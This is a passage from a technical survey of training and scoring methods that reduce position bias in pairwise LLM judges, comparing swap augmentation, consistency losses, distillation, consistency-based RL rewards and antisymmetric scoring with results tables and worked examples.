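| Park and colleagues | MT-Bench | 88.3% → 88.4% | 78.7% → 80.5% |

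In Zhu and colleagues' study, training on swapped comparisons cut the share of verdicts that changed with the answer order from 26.6% to 21.1%, a reduction of about a fifth. These figures include changes to or from a tie. Most of the improvement came from a drop in changes that favored the first answer, from 19.8% of pairs to 15.3%.

Even that improvement may not come entirely from symmetry, because swapped copies double the number of training examples. Zhu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 10,000 records without swapping, and its consistency rose to 78.3%, nearly the same as with 3,500 swapped records. Interpolating between their results suggests that 7,000 fresh records would have given about 77% consistency and 78% accuracy. If that rough estimate is right, a swapped copy improves consistency more than a fresh record does, but accuracy less. Using a larger model improved consistency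 more than either method, with the 33B version reaching 85.2% on 3,500 records without swapping.

*DashArena* better separates the effect of swapping from the effect of extra training. Its unswapped judge saw the 255 pairs for four epochs and its swapped judge saw 510 records for two, so both processed 1,020 examples and extra training can't explain the difference between them. Swapping raised consistency by 10.1 points, but the test was small and the size of the effect is uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 19.2). The unswapped judge favored the second dashboard, choosing the first only 42.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the swapped judge. A judge trained with swapping on only 64 pairs was consistent on 91.9% of tests, more than the judge trained without it on all 255.

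Park and colleagues found a different pattern, in which accuracy rose on all three benchmarks (by 5.0 points on LLMBar) but consistency rose on one, fell on another and barely changed on the third. They concluded that swapping did not significantly improve agreement between the orders. The fall in consistency on HHH looks less serious as a count, since 3.2% of the benchmark's 221 pairs is about seven.

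If the judge always picked a winner, the identity from the first section shows where the extra accuracy came from. On LLMBar, the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders fell from 17.9% to 14.6%, and the flip rate fell from 11.5% to 8.1%. On MT-Bench, the flip rate stayed at about 12%, so nearly all of the gain came from correcting errors about content, where the judge had got a pair wrong in both orders. Swapping may have reduced these errors by making training pairs harder to memorize, or simply by providing more training, since Park and colleagues do not report matching the number of examples.

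The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference in consistency. With 268,000 records in which either the first or the second answer can win, a judge has many chances to learn that position is uninformative, even if each pair appears in only one order. Zhu and colleagues' 7B model also became more consistent with more data, rising without swapping from 73.5% with 3,500 records to 82.6% with 100,000. Park and colleagues' judge had less room to improve, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the *DashArena* judge started at 83.8% and still gained ten points. The studies also differ in base model, in test data and in whether they allow ties, so the comparison is only suggestive. Swapping seems most useful for a judge trained on a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons.

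### Penalizing disagreement directly

Swap augmentation discourages disagreement only through the errors that it causes. A consistency loss adds a separate penalty for it. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, used one for symmetric classification, in which the answer should be the same in either order. An example is deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. For sentences x and y, the loss is

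L = CE(x,y) + CE(y,x) + λ · D(p_xy ‖ p_yx).

CE is the ordinary cross-entropy in each order, D measures the distance between the model's two predicted distributions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For D, Kumar and Joshi tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p·log(p/r) over the possible answers for distributions p and r, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. They raised λ from 0 to 100 during training, so that the model first learned to classify and then to make similar predictions in both orders. With a constant λ, training took about 15 epochs instead of at most three.

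This formula would ruin a judge if a developer applied it unchanged. The judge in the running example gives "the first one is better" a probability of 0.80 when a comes first and 0.65 when b comes first. The penalty would push those two numbers together, and once they were equal the judge's preference would be zero and only the position effect would remain. A judge needs the antisymmetric version, which compares probabilities for the same content:

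L = CE(a,b) + CE(b,a) + λ · D(p_ab ‖ 1 − p_ba).

The adaptation compares 0.80 with 0.35, the two probabilities for a. The KL divergence between them is 0.42, against 0.06 for the wrong comparison. Kumar and Joshi named this adaptation as future work and did not test it.

The weight λ fixes the weakness of plain augmentation on close pairs. In the earlier case, with a preference of 0.05 and a position effect of 0.1, the position effect adds only about 0.0025 to the two cross-entropy terms together. The KL penalty is also small, about 0.005, but a weight of 100 raises it to 0.5. The penalty needs no labels, so a developer could also apply it to unlabeled pairs from the task that the judge will face. It can't replace the labeled data, because a judge that gives every candidate 50% incurs no penalty.

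Kumar and Joshi had already trained their baselines on both orders, so their results show what the penalty adds to augmentation. They tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on three sets of sentence pairs. The KL penalty raised consistency from 96.6% to 99.3% on the first set, from 96.0% to 98.1% on the second and from 91.1% to 97.7% on the third. Accuracy fell by 2.4, 3.1 and 5.3 points, though they report that these losses were not statistically significant. The Jensen–Shannon penalty seems to offer a better trade-off. It raised consistency to 98.9%, 98.1% and 96.9%, while accuracy rose by 0.2 points on the first set and fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points on the others.

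The penalty did more harm on tasks where order matters. After the paraphrase training, Kumar and Joshi fine-tuned the same models to decide whether one text follows from another, which can be true in one direction and false in the other. On QNLI, a dataset built from questions and passages, accuracy was 87.9% for the baseline and 71.2% for the model trained with the KL penalty. On RTE, a smaller dataset, the baseline scored 63.0% and the penalty model 51.6%, close to guessing between two answers. Accuracy on single sentences did not change.

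A judge sometimes has to make the same kind of directional decision, for instance when it checks whether an answer follows from a source. The antisymmetric penalty swaps only the candidates, so it doesn't train the judge to confuse a source with an answer. But the damage in Kumar and Joshi's experiment extended to tasks that the penalty wasn't applied to, so a developer would need to test for similar damage.

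### Distilling both orders into one pass

Augmentation needs labels that identify the better candidate. Distillation instead trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's averaged verdicts. In Liusie and colleagues' version, the teacher judges each training pair in both orders and averages the probabilities for each candidate. The student receives the pair in one order and is trained to minimize the KL divergence between the teacher's average and its own prediction. The target is the same whichever order the student receives.

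If the teacher is the judge in the running example, the student's target for a is 0.58 in both orders. The student therefore learns the result of swap-and-average, including the shrinkage toward one half and any errors that averaging does not remove.

Liusie and colleagues used FlanT5-11B as the teacher and models with 110 to 330 million parameters as students. The task was to compare summaries of news articles, with human ratings as the reference. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the larger students, DeBERTa-large.

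| Quality compared | Teacher, one order | Teacher, both orders | Student, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 61.6 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| Faithfulness to the article | 70.5 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fluency | 55.6 | 61.4 | 64.9 |

The student's probabilities moved by only 0.03–0.04 when the answer order changed, compared with 0.38–0.44 for the teacher. The student learned order invariance much better than it learned the teacher's judgment. It kept about half of the accuracy gained by averaging on coherence and about a tenth on faithfulness, but it outperformed the averaged teacher on fluency.

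Low order sensitivity is of little use if the student can't do the task. On RACE++, a set of reading questions with four options, the averaged teacher (here Llama2-7B) scored 68.3%. The DeBERTa-large student scored only 47.9%, and RoBERTa-large, another student of the same size, scored 26.9%, barely better than chance. Yet DeBERTa-large's probabilities changed by only 0.11 with the order, compared with 0.67 for the teacher.

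For such tasks, Liusie and colleagues gave the student the teacher's verdict from a single order as an extra input, which the student learned to correct. This raised DeBERTa-large to 68.1%, level with the averaged teacher, but also raised the student's order sensitivity to 0.25. Each question then needs a teacher call as well as a student call.

Most of the extra computation happens before deployment. The developer must call the teacher twice for each training pair, or 24 times for each question with four options, once for each order. If the teacher returns only verdicts, the developer can sample them under random orders and use each option's share of the votes as the target. On RACE++, performance leveled off at 32 samples per question.

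A small student needed only about 2,000 training examples to learn to compare summaries for coherence. Labeling them took 4,000 teacher calls, because the teacher judged each pair in both orders. Training the student therefore saves teacher calls once there are more than about 2,000 new pairs to judge, provided they resemble the training pairs. Liusie and colleagues tested students only on the kind of data the students had trained on, so they did not examine whether the learned invariance carries over to other tasks. FlanT5's behavior gives reason to doubt that it does.

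### Random order and the stability of Rubric-ARM

Random order also works in reinforcement learning, where the judge learns from rewards for correct verdicts rather than from written examples. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8-billion-parameter models. One model writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and the other judges two answers against them. Both first learn from written examples, then take turns at reinforcement learning. The training program shuffles the two answers during the judge's turns.

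To test for position bias, Xu and colleagues ran several judges on six benchmarks with the answers in a fixed order, in the reverse order, and in a random order for each pair. The bias was sometimes extreme. RRM-7B, a rival judge that reasons before giving its verdict, was tested on the instruction-following benchmark PPE-IFEval and scored 75.8% in one fixed order and 29.6% in the other. Under random order it scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

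For each judge, Xu and colleagues took the gap between its highest and lowest accuracy on each benchmark and averaged the gaps.

| Judge | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, built on a DeepSeek model | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen-2.5 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 |

A judge's flip rate can be higher than these accuracy gaps, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Each gap is the share of pairs that the judge gets right only in the first order, minus the share that it gets right only in the second. If a benchmark puts the better answer first in half of its pairs, a judge that always picks the first candidate scores 50% in both orders and shows no gap, although it flips on every pair. RRM-7B must have flipped on at least 46% of the PPE-IFEval pairs, but Rubric-ARM's small gap doesn't show that it rarely flips.

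Xu and colleagues credit shuffling with greatly reducing position bias, but they did not train a version without it. The closest comparison is Rubric-RM, an earlier system that also separates writing criteria from judging. It learned only from written examples, and its average gap was already 2.5 points, so Rubric-ARM's shuffled reinforcement learning can't be the reason Rubric-RM was more stable than RRM-7B. Rubric-ARM's gap was 1.2 points smaller than Rubric-RM's, but that difference reflects all of its reinforcement learning, which also made the judge more accurate, and not only the shuffling. Some of the difference may be noise, since Rubric-ARM's judge samples its output at random and can change its verdict even when the order stays the same.

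When Xu and colleagues use Rubric-ARM to train other models, they still call it twice per comparison, once in each order, rather than rely on this stability, although they think training with random order made the judge more useful. In one method, they keep a pair of answers only if the two verdicts agree. In another, they compare each new answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons that the new answer wins (0, one half or 1).

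## Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement across orders

Rubric-ARM's training rewards each correct verdict, regardless of which answer the judge chose when the same pair appeared in the other order. Several other methods make the reward depend on the verdicts in both orders. Unlike Kumar and Joshi's consistency loss, which uses the judge's probabilities, these rewards need only its final verdicts. They therefore suit judges that reason in writing, whose probability for a candidate changes with each piece of reasoning.

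Most of these methods build on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge samples several outputs for the same prompt, and a program gives each output a reward, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and limits how much the model can change in each step. If three of four verdicts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

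### Rewarding only pairs judged correctly in both orders

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used GRPO to train Llama models as judges that reason before giving a verdict. Each of the 22,000 training pairs has a known winner. The worse answer responds to an altered version of the question for chat prompts and reaches a wrong result for math problems.

Researchers trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. The first was trained on each pair in a single random order and the second on both orders, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The third was trained on both orders in the same batch and received a reward of 1 only if it judged the pair correctly in both.

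This consistency reward matters most on pairs that the judge can't tell apart. If the judge always picks the first candidate, its ordinary rewards average one half. If it picks the same answer in both orders, it is right twice or wrong twice, which also averages one half over many such pairs. Ordinary rewards therefore don't discourage it from relying on position. Under the consistency reward, picking by position earns nothing, while picking the same answer in both orders still earns one half on average.

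When the judge can tell the answers apart, the reward concentrates training on the weaker order. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. If the verdicts are independent, it is right in both orders 18% of the time. Raising the 20% to 30% would increase that to 27%, while raising the 90% to 100% would increase it only to 20%.

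The drawback is a sparser training signal. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five outputs per prompt. If a judge is right 30% of the time in each order, and a program pairs each output from one order with a different output from the other, there is a 62% chance that no pair has two correct verdicts and all the rewards are zero. With ordinary rewards, the five verdicts in one order are all right or all wrong only 17% of the time.

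The table gives results, as percentages, on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 answer pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. The last three judges score each answer separately, so they can produce ties, but answer order can't change their verdicts.

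| Judge | Flips or ties: PPE | Flips or ties: JudgeBench | Consistent accuracy: PPE | Consistent accuracy: JudgeBench | Accuracy in each order: PPE | Accuracy in each order: JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no judge training | 44.1 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 54.7, 54.1 | 67.4, 42.3 |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 25.7 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 30.3 | 53.0, 52.4 | 38.2, 62.8 |
| J1-8B, one random order | 36.7 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 58.3, 57.6 | 48.3, 59.4 |
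| J1-8B, both orders | 36.8 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 59.2, 58.4 | 63.1, 51.4 |
| J1-8B, consistency reward | 28.7 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 58.4, 58.2 | 52.3, 64.6 |
| J1-70B, both orders | 21.9 | 20.6 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 72.9, 72.3 | 68.9, 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 25.1 | 26.9 | 42.9 | 46.3 | – | – |
| J1-8B, separate scores | 9.4 | 8.0 | 53.8 | 57.7 | – | – |
| J1-70B, separate scores | 13.7 | 16.6 | 65.0 | 60.0 | – | – |

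On PPE Correctness, showing the judge both orders barely changed the flip rate (36.7% and 36.8%), while the consistency reward cut it to 28.7%. On JudgeBench, by contrast, both-order data reduced flips by 5.2 points and the consistency reward by only another 1.7 points, or about six of the benchmark's 350 pairs.

The consistency reward made the 8B judge more consistent on PPE Correctness without making it more accurate. Consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but accuracy averaged over the two orders fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. These figures imply that the share of pairs with exactly one correct verdict fell from 39.4% to 28.8%, while the share with no correct verdict rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Where the judge stopped changing its verdict with the order, it settled on the correct answer about as often as it would have by guessing, which is what the reward encourages when the judge can't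 tell which answer is better.

A judge with a low flip rate can still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner flipped less often on PPE Correctness than any of the 8B pairwise J1 judges, but its accuracy was only about 53%.

The 70B pairwise judge was trained on both orders with the ordinary reward, so its lower flip rate comes from its size rather than the consistency reward. Its verdict still changed when the answers were swapped on about a fifth of the pairs in each benchmark.

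### Scoring each answer separately

Answer order can't affect a judge that sees only one answer at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge using the same pairs. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and both scores earn a reward of 1 if the better answer scores higher. On PPE Correctness, the 8B version had a consistent accuracy of 53.8%, almost ten points above the best pairwise version.

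Most of that advantage comes from consistent accuracy giving no credit for flips. With half credit for ties, the separate scorer's accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3% over both orders. On JudgeBench the scorer is ahead by about three points, but at 70B it trails on both benchmarks.

Ties are a larger problem when quality is subjective. On human preferences between chat answers, the 70B scorer chose the preferred answer 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the scorer's rate to 65.1%, because averages rarely tie, but this requires 64 calls per pair.

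### A separate reward for agreement and a shared baseline

J1 gives zero reward both when the judge's verdict changes with answer order and when the verdict is wrong in both orders. Zheng and colleagues reward these cases differently in permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO), which adds a reward for agreement across orders to the reward for correctness. PA-GRPO also compares verdicts across orders, whereas ordinary GRPO compares them only within one order.

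For each pair, the judge produces N verdicts with a first and N with b first. These 2N verdicts form a permutation group. Each verdict earns

r = correctness + λ · agreement.

Correctness is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For agreement, a program matches verdict number i in one order with verdict number i in the other. Both earn +1 if they select the same answer and −1 if they don't. The weight λ is 1 by default. (Small terms for length and format are left out here.) The advantage is

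A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 2N rewards. Ordinary GRPO would compute a separate mean and standard deviation for each order.

Suppose a is the better answer and N is 2. Three of the four verdicts are right:

| Order and sample | Choice | Correctness | Agreement | Total reward | PA-GRPO advantage | Ordinary GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
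| a first, sample 1 | a | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| a first, sample 2 | a | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| b first, sample 1 | b | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.51 | −1 |
| b first, sample 2 | a | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |

The total rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.66. When answer a comes first, both verdicts are right, so ordinary GRPO scores them the same and that order provides no training signal. PA-GRPO compares them with the whole group, so they still affect training.

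Matching samples by number can give the same verdict different advantages. When answer a comes first, both samples give the same correct verdict, but the first sample has a negative advantage because the sample it was matched with in the other order was wrong. If the program had matched the samples the other way round, the second sample would have been penalized instead. A developer could remove this noise without drawing more samples by comparing each verdict with every verdict in the other order. The four total rewards would then be 1, 1, −2 and 2, with advantages of 0.33, 0.33, −1.67 and 1.00, so every correct verdict would have a positive advantage.

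The shared baseline is most useful when a judge has a strong position bias. A judge that picks the first candidate 95% of the time gives eight identical verdicts in one order about two times in three, and it then learns nothing from that order under ordinary GRPO. If all sixteen verdicts pick the first candidate, PA-GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to those that chose a and −1 to those that chose b. Training then raises the log-odds of picking the first candidate when a comes first and lowers them when b does. In the notation of the first section, if these changes are equal, they strengthen the preference for a and leave the position effect unchanged. Once the preference exceeds the position effect, the judge's verdict on that pair no longer changes with the order.

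### PA-GRPO against ordinary GRPO and other methods

Zheng and colleagues trained three models on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They kept only pairs for which Llama-3.1-8B chose a different answer when the order was swapped, and sampled eight verdicts for each order. Their ordinary GRPO baseline also used both orders but handled them as unrelated prompts.

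The other baselines include PIF, a supervised method that trains the model on deliberately wrong combinations of labels and answers, and UniBias, which switches off parts of the network that seem to cause the bias. The calibration methods PriDe and CalibraEval correct the model's probabilities without changing the model itself.

PriDe runs a small sample of pairs in both orders and averages each label's log-probability across the two orders to estimate the position effect on each pair. It then averages these estimates over the sample and removes the result from each later verdict, which takes a single call. This correction is similar to the fitted constant of Liusie and colleagues. CalibraEval instead learns a curve that corrects the judge's probabilities to make verdicts agree after a swap. The curve preserves the ranking of probabilities, so with two candidates it can change a verdict only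 by moving the cutoff away from 0.5. Neither method, nor a fitted constant, can correct a judge that favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others.

The table averages consistency and accuracy over four judge benchmarks: MT-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and PreferenceBench, in which each prompt comes with its own criteria.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: consistency, accuracy | Qwen3-8B: consistency, accuracy | Qwen3-32B: consistency, accuracy |
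|---|---|---|---|
| No training or correction | 28.5, 54.0 | 61.5, 69.2 | 78.7, 76.1 |
| CalibraEval | 34.2, 60.7 | 65.6, 69.8 | 78.5, 75.2 |
| PriDe | 46.1, 65.4 | 66.8, 71.6 | 81.1, 76.5 |
| UniBias | 53.1, 66.7 | 45.0, 65.4 | 81.7, 76.4 |
| PIF | 64.4, 64.4 | 71.8, 72.8 | 84.1, 80.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.7, 69.3 | 77.3, 74.6 | 86.6, 79.9 |
| PA-GRPO | 79.1, 73.0 | 83.7, 78.1 | 87.8, 80.4 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement in consistency. PA-GRPO adds another 4.4 and 6.4 points for the two 8B models, but only about 1 point for Qwen3-32B. Calibration helps much less than training, and UniBias lowers Qwen3-8B's consistency by more than 16 points.

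The comparison with untrained Llama exaggerates the effect of training, because that model answered directly while the PA-GRPO version reasoned first. When the untrained model also reasoned, its average consistency was 63.6%. PA-GRPO without reasoning reached 75.6%, so the training substantially helps a judge that answers directly.

In an ablation on Llama, Zheng and colleagues added the method's two parts to ordinary GRPO, separately and together. Average consistency rose from 74.7% to 76.1% with the agreement reward and to 76.2% with the shared baseline. It rose to 79.1% with both, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Average accuracy changed by at most about half a point with either part alone and rose by 3.7 points with both.

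More than half of that accuracy gain comes from JudgeBench, where Llama's figures again don't fit the identity from the first section. The gains on MT-Bench (1.9 points) and PreferenceBench (4.0 points) are more trustworthy.

PA-GRPO didn't always improve accuracy. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 86.8% to 84.4% and Qwen3-32B's on JudgeBench from 61.4% to 59.4%. PIF was also more accurate than PA-GRPO in a few cases, including Llama on RewardBench (73.7% against 71.0%). The two methods had the same average accuracy on Qwen3-32B.

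### How a reward for agreement can entrench errors

A judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders, so it matters whether training rewards all agreement or only correct agreement. The table compares the rewards for a judge's two verdicts on one pair of answers.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Correctness only | Correct in both (J1) | PA-GRPO, λ = 1 | Agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
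| Both right | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Both wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a judge is right 30% of the time in each order, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough. If the reward depends only on agreement, a wrong verdict has a 70% chance of matching the verdict in the other order, and a right one has a 30% chance. Training makes the wrong verdict more common, which makes it even more likely to match, until the judge picks the worse answer every time. J1's reward avoids this problem because a right verdict receives an average reward of 0.3 and a wrong one receives zero.

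PA-GRPO falls in between. If a verdict's partner in the other order is right, a right verdict earns 2 and a wrong one earns −2. If the partner is wrong, the verdict earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, because the rewards for agreement and correctness cancel out. So when the judge nearly always gets a pair wrong in one order, being right in the other earns almost no extra reward.

A higher weight on agreement can make a wrong verdict earn more reward than a right one. With λ = 2, if the judge's verdict in the other order is wrong, a right verdict earns −1 and a wrong one earns +1. At this weight, a wrong verdict earns more on average whenever the judge is right less than 25% of the time in the other order.

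Zheng and colleagues tried this weight on Llama. On MT-Bench, consistency rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. The share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose from 16.3% to 18.1%. The effect is small and doesn't appear on every benchmark. Their choice of training data may have limited the effect, because when Llama flips on a pair, it gets that pair right in one of the two orders.

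Subtracting consistent accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs on which a judge picks the wrong answer in both orders. The next table compares PA-GRPO, at the default weight, with ordinary GRPO. Each cell gives the change in the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, followed by the change in the share judged wrongly in both, in percentage points.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
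|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.3, +1.1 | +4.2, −2.0 | +3.5, −1.4 | +0.8, +5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.7, +1.2 | +10.5, −3.1 | +7.5, +4.8 | +0.4, +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.1, −0.1 | −1.7, +2.7 | +2.9, −1.1 | +2.7, −2.0 |

In nine of the twelve cases, consistently right verdicts increased more than consistently wrong ones, so PA-GRPO usually does better than settling flipped verdicts at random. The main exception is RewardBench, where Llama's consistency rose by 5.8 points, but 5.0 of those points were pairs it now got wrong in both orders.

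### Using the judge's own majority as the label

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement without using correct answers in the reward. The judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, each counted as +1 if it favors one answer and −1 if it favors the other. A program adds the average of these values to the average of the labels that the pair received in earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, and each verdict earns +1 for matching it or −1 for contradicting it. Matching verdicts whose written critiques most resemble the others earn an extra 0.1.

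Early mistakes are hard to undo under this rule. If every earlier label favored the wrong answer, their average is −1. Even if all eight new verdicts favor the right answer, the sum is zero, so the pair gets no label in that round. If only seven of the eight do, the label is still wrong, and training pushes the judge back toward its old mistake.

The reward doesn't compare swapped orders either. If position bias makes the judge pick the first candidate in most of its eight samples, that choice becomes the label.

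Despite this, the method raised Qwen3-4B's consistent accuracy from 69.7% to 74.2% on RewardBench and from 50.0% to 56.1% on JudgeBench. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached only 71.4% and 51.1%. The majority is presumably right more often than wrong on these pairs, so following it helps on average. The earlier labels seem to stabilize it, since removing them lowered Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks by 3.2 points.

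The training also depended partly on human labels, which Liang and colleagues used to discard pairs on which all eight of the judge's initial verdicts were correct. That leaves the harder pairs, including those on which most of those verdicts were wrong. Consistent accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge also became more consistent in its errors on such pairs.

### Measuring stable but wrong answers

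Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, propose a measure of this failure called the overconfidence rate. They show a model the same question with its supporting material in eight random orders and find its most common wrong answer. The overconfidence rate is the share of orders that produce this answer, averaged over questions. They tested models on retrieval, math and sentiment tasks, but did not test judges.

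The measure revealed a weakness of supervised training on these tasks. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA, where the model must find an answer in one of five documents. Consistency here means the share of orders that produce the model's most common answer. DGAO (dual group advantage optimization) is Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Overconfidence rate |
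|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one order | 58.7% | 81.2% | 25.9% |
| Supervised, eight orders | 56.3% | 86.5% | 33.5% |
| DGAO | 62.5% | 84.7% | 25.4% |

Supervised training on eight orders gave the most consistent model, but much of the added consistency was in wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it cut accuracy from 22.9% to 14.4%. The eight-order model trained on eight times as many examples with the same 2,000 answers, so overfitting may explain part of the drop. This doesn't mean swap augmentation would also make a judge less accurate, and the studies in the previous section mostly found small gains in accuracy.

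For a pairwise judge, the overconfidence rate is the same as the error rate, so it adds no information. Each pair counts as 1 if the judge is wrong in both orders, one half if its verdict changes with the order, and 0 if it is right in both. The share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders, used above to compare PA-GRPO with GRPO, is a better measure for judges.

DGAO's formula also deserves a closer look. Let r be the reward for one answer (1 if correct, 0 if not), G the average reward over all eight orders of the question, and B the average over the whole training batch. Before a final normalization, the advantage is

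α(G − B) + (1 − α)(r − G).

Chu and colleagues describe G − B as a reward for stability and r − G as a reward for accuracy. At their default α of 0.5, G cancels out and the advantage is (r − B)/2. The method therefore has no separate reward for stability at this setting. It rewards each correct answer and uses the whole batch as the baseline.

This baseline seems to help by itself. With α = 0, the method compares each answer only with answers to other orders of the same question, and consistency on SearchQA was 80.3%. Raising α to 0.5 increased consistency to 84.7% and accuracy from 62.0% to 62.5%. The gain resembles the one from PA-GRPO's shared baseline, since both methods compare each answer with a wider set of outputs.

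When α is above 0.5, the group average does affect the advantage, and a trade-off between consistency and accuracy appears. At α = 0.8, a wrong answer to a question the model gets right in seven of eight orders has a higher advantage than a right answer to a question it gets right in only one. Consistency on SearchQA rose to 87.5%, but accuracy fell to 59.8% and the overconfidence rate rose to 26.4%.

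Training with DGAO took about as long as training with ordinary GRPO and nearly four times as long as supervised training on one order. DGAO requires no extra computation when the model is in use.

### Judges that target order bias indirectly

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also describes a consistency reward, but that reward measures correctness against reference scores instead of comparing one verdict with another. A pairwise verdict earns 2 points if it matches the ranking implied by the reference scores and nothing otherwise. A score for a single answer earns up to 2 points, depending on how close it is to the reference score. This can make pairwise verdicts and separate scores agree, because both move toward the same reference.

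FairJudge deals with order bias in an earlier training stage, which uses DPO after supervised learning. Its training data vary the order, length and format of the answers. The judge learns to prefer a stronger model's judgment to one from itself or a weaker model. If the stronger model has a position bias, the judge may learn it too.

The 8B judge's pairwise verdicts matched its separate scores on 65.5% of tests, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. A judge could improve on this measure and still change its verdict just as often when the answers swap places. Leaving DPO out of training lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 75.7%, and leaving out GRPO lowered it to 74.5%.

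In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to improve the reasoning behind a judge's verdict. As well as comparing answers, their judge learns to compare two of its own analyses of the same pair, one that led to the right verdict and one that led to the wrong one. They report an improvement of 10.2 points on position bias over leading judges, although the reward doesn't include agreement across orders. Better analysis could plausibly reduce position bias, because when a judge prefers the right answer more strongly, position can change fewer verdicts.

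However, ReflectRM's full procedure takes 15 calls for each pair, compared with two for judging the pair in both orders. The judge writes eight analyses, compares the one it wrote most confidently with each of the other seven, and takes a majority vote among those that win.

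## Scoring functions that are antisymmetric by construction

The training methods described so far reduce flips but aren't guaranteed to eliminate them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that reads both answers in one prompt remains highly asymmetric even after training on randomly shuffled pairs. A developer can instead use a formula that makes the score reverse sign when the answers are swapped, whatever weights the network learns.

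### Scoring each answer alone and subtracting

The simplest such formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The judge reads the question with answer a and returns a number, r(a), then does the same for answer b. The probability that a is better is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts log-odds into a probability. If r(a) is 2.1 and r(b) is 0.9, the log-odds are 1.2, and swapping the answers changes them to −1.2.

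Order can't affect the score r(a), because the judge's input includes neither answer b nor the position of answer a. Order only determines which score the program subtracts from the other. Standard reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, work this way, and so does the J1 variant that scores answers separately.

Answer order also has no effect on training. The usual loss, −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), is the same for a comparison and its swapped copy, so swap augmentation adds nothing. A developer could list the better answer first in every record without teaching the judge to favor the first position.

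Separate scoring also takes less compute than joint reading in both orders. For a question of 50 tokens and two answers of 200 tokens each, the judge processes 500 tokens with separate scoring, 450 with one joint reading, and 900 with joint readings in both orders. The saving grows with the number of answers. Eight answers to the same question form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 joint readings, while separate scoring takes eight readings.

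### The conditions in DirectRanker

Ranking networks for search used this structure before language models became judges. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, proposed one called DirectRanker and proved which of its parts make it antisymmetric. Two copies of the same subnetwork turn documents x and y into feature vectors f(x) and f(y). A single output neuron then weights the difference and applies an activation function τ:

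s(x,y) = τ(w · [f(x) − f(y)]).

The score is antisymmetric if the two copies share all their weights, the output neuron has no bias term (a constant added before the activation), and its activation function τ satisfies τ(−z) = −τ(z).

A bias term would create a position effect by adding the same amount in favor of whichever document comes first. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero would also break the symmetry, because it would turn 0.4 and −0.4 into 0.4 and 0.

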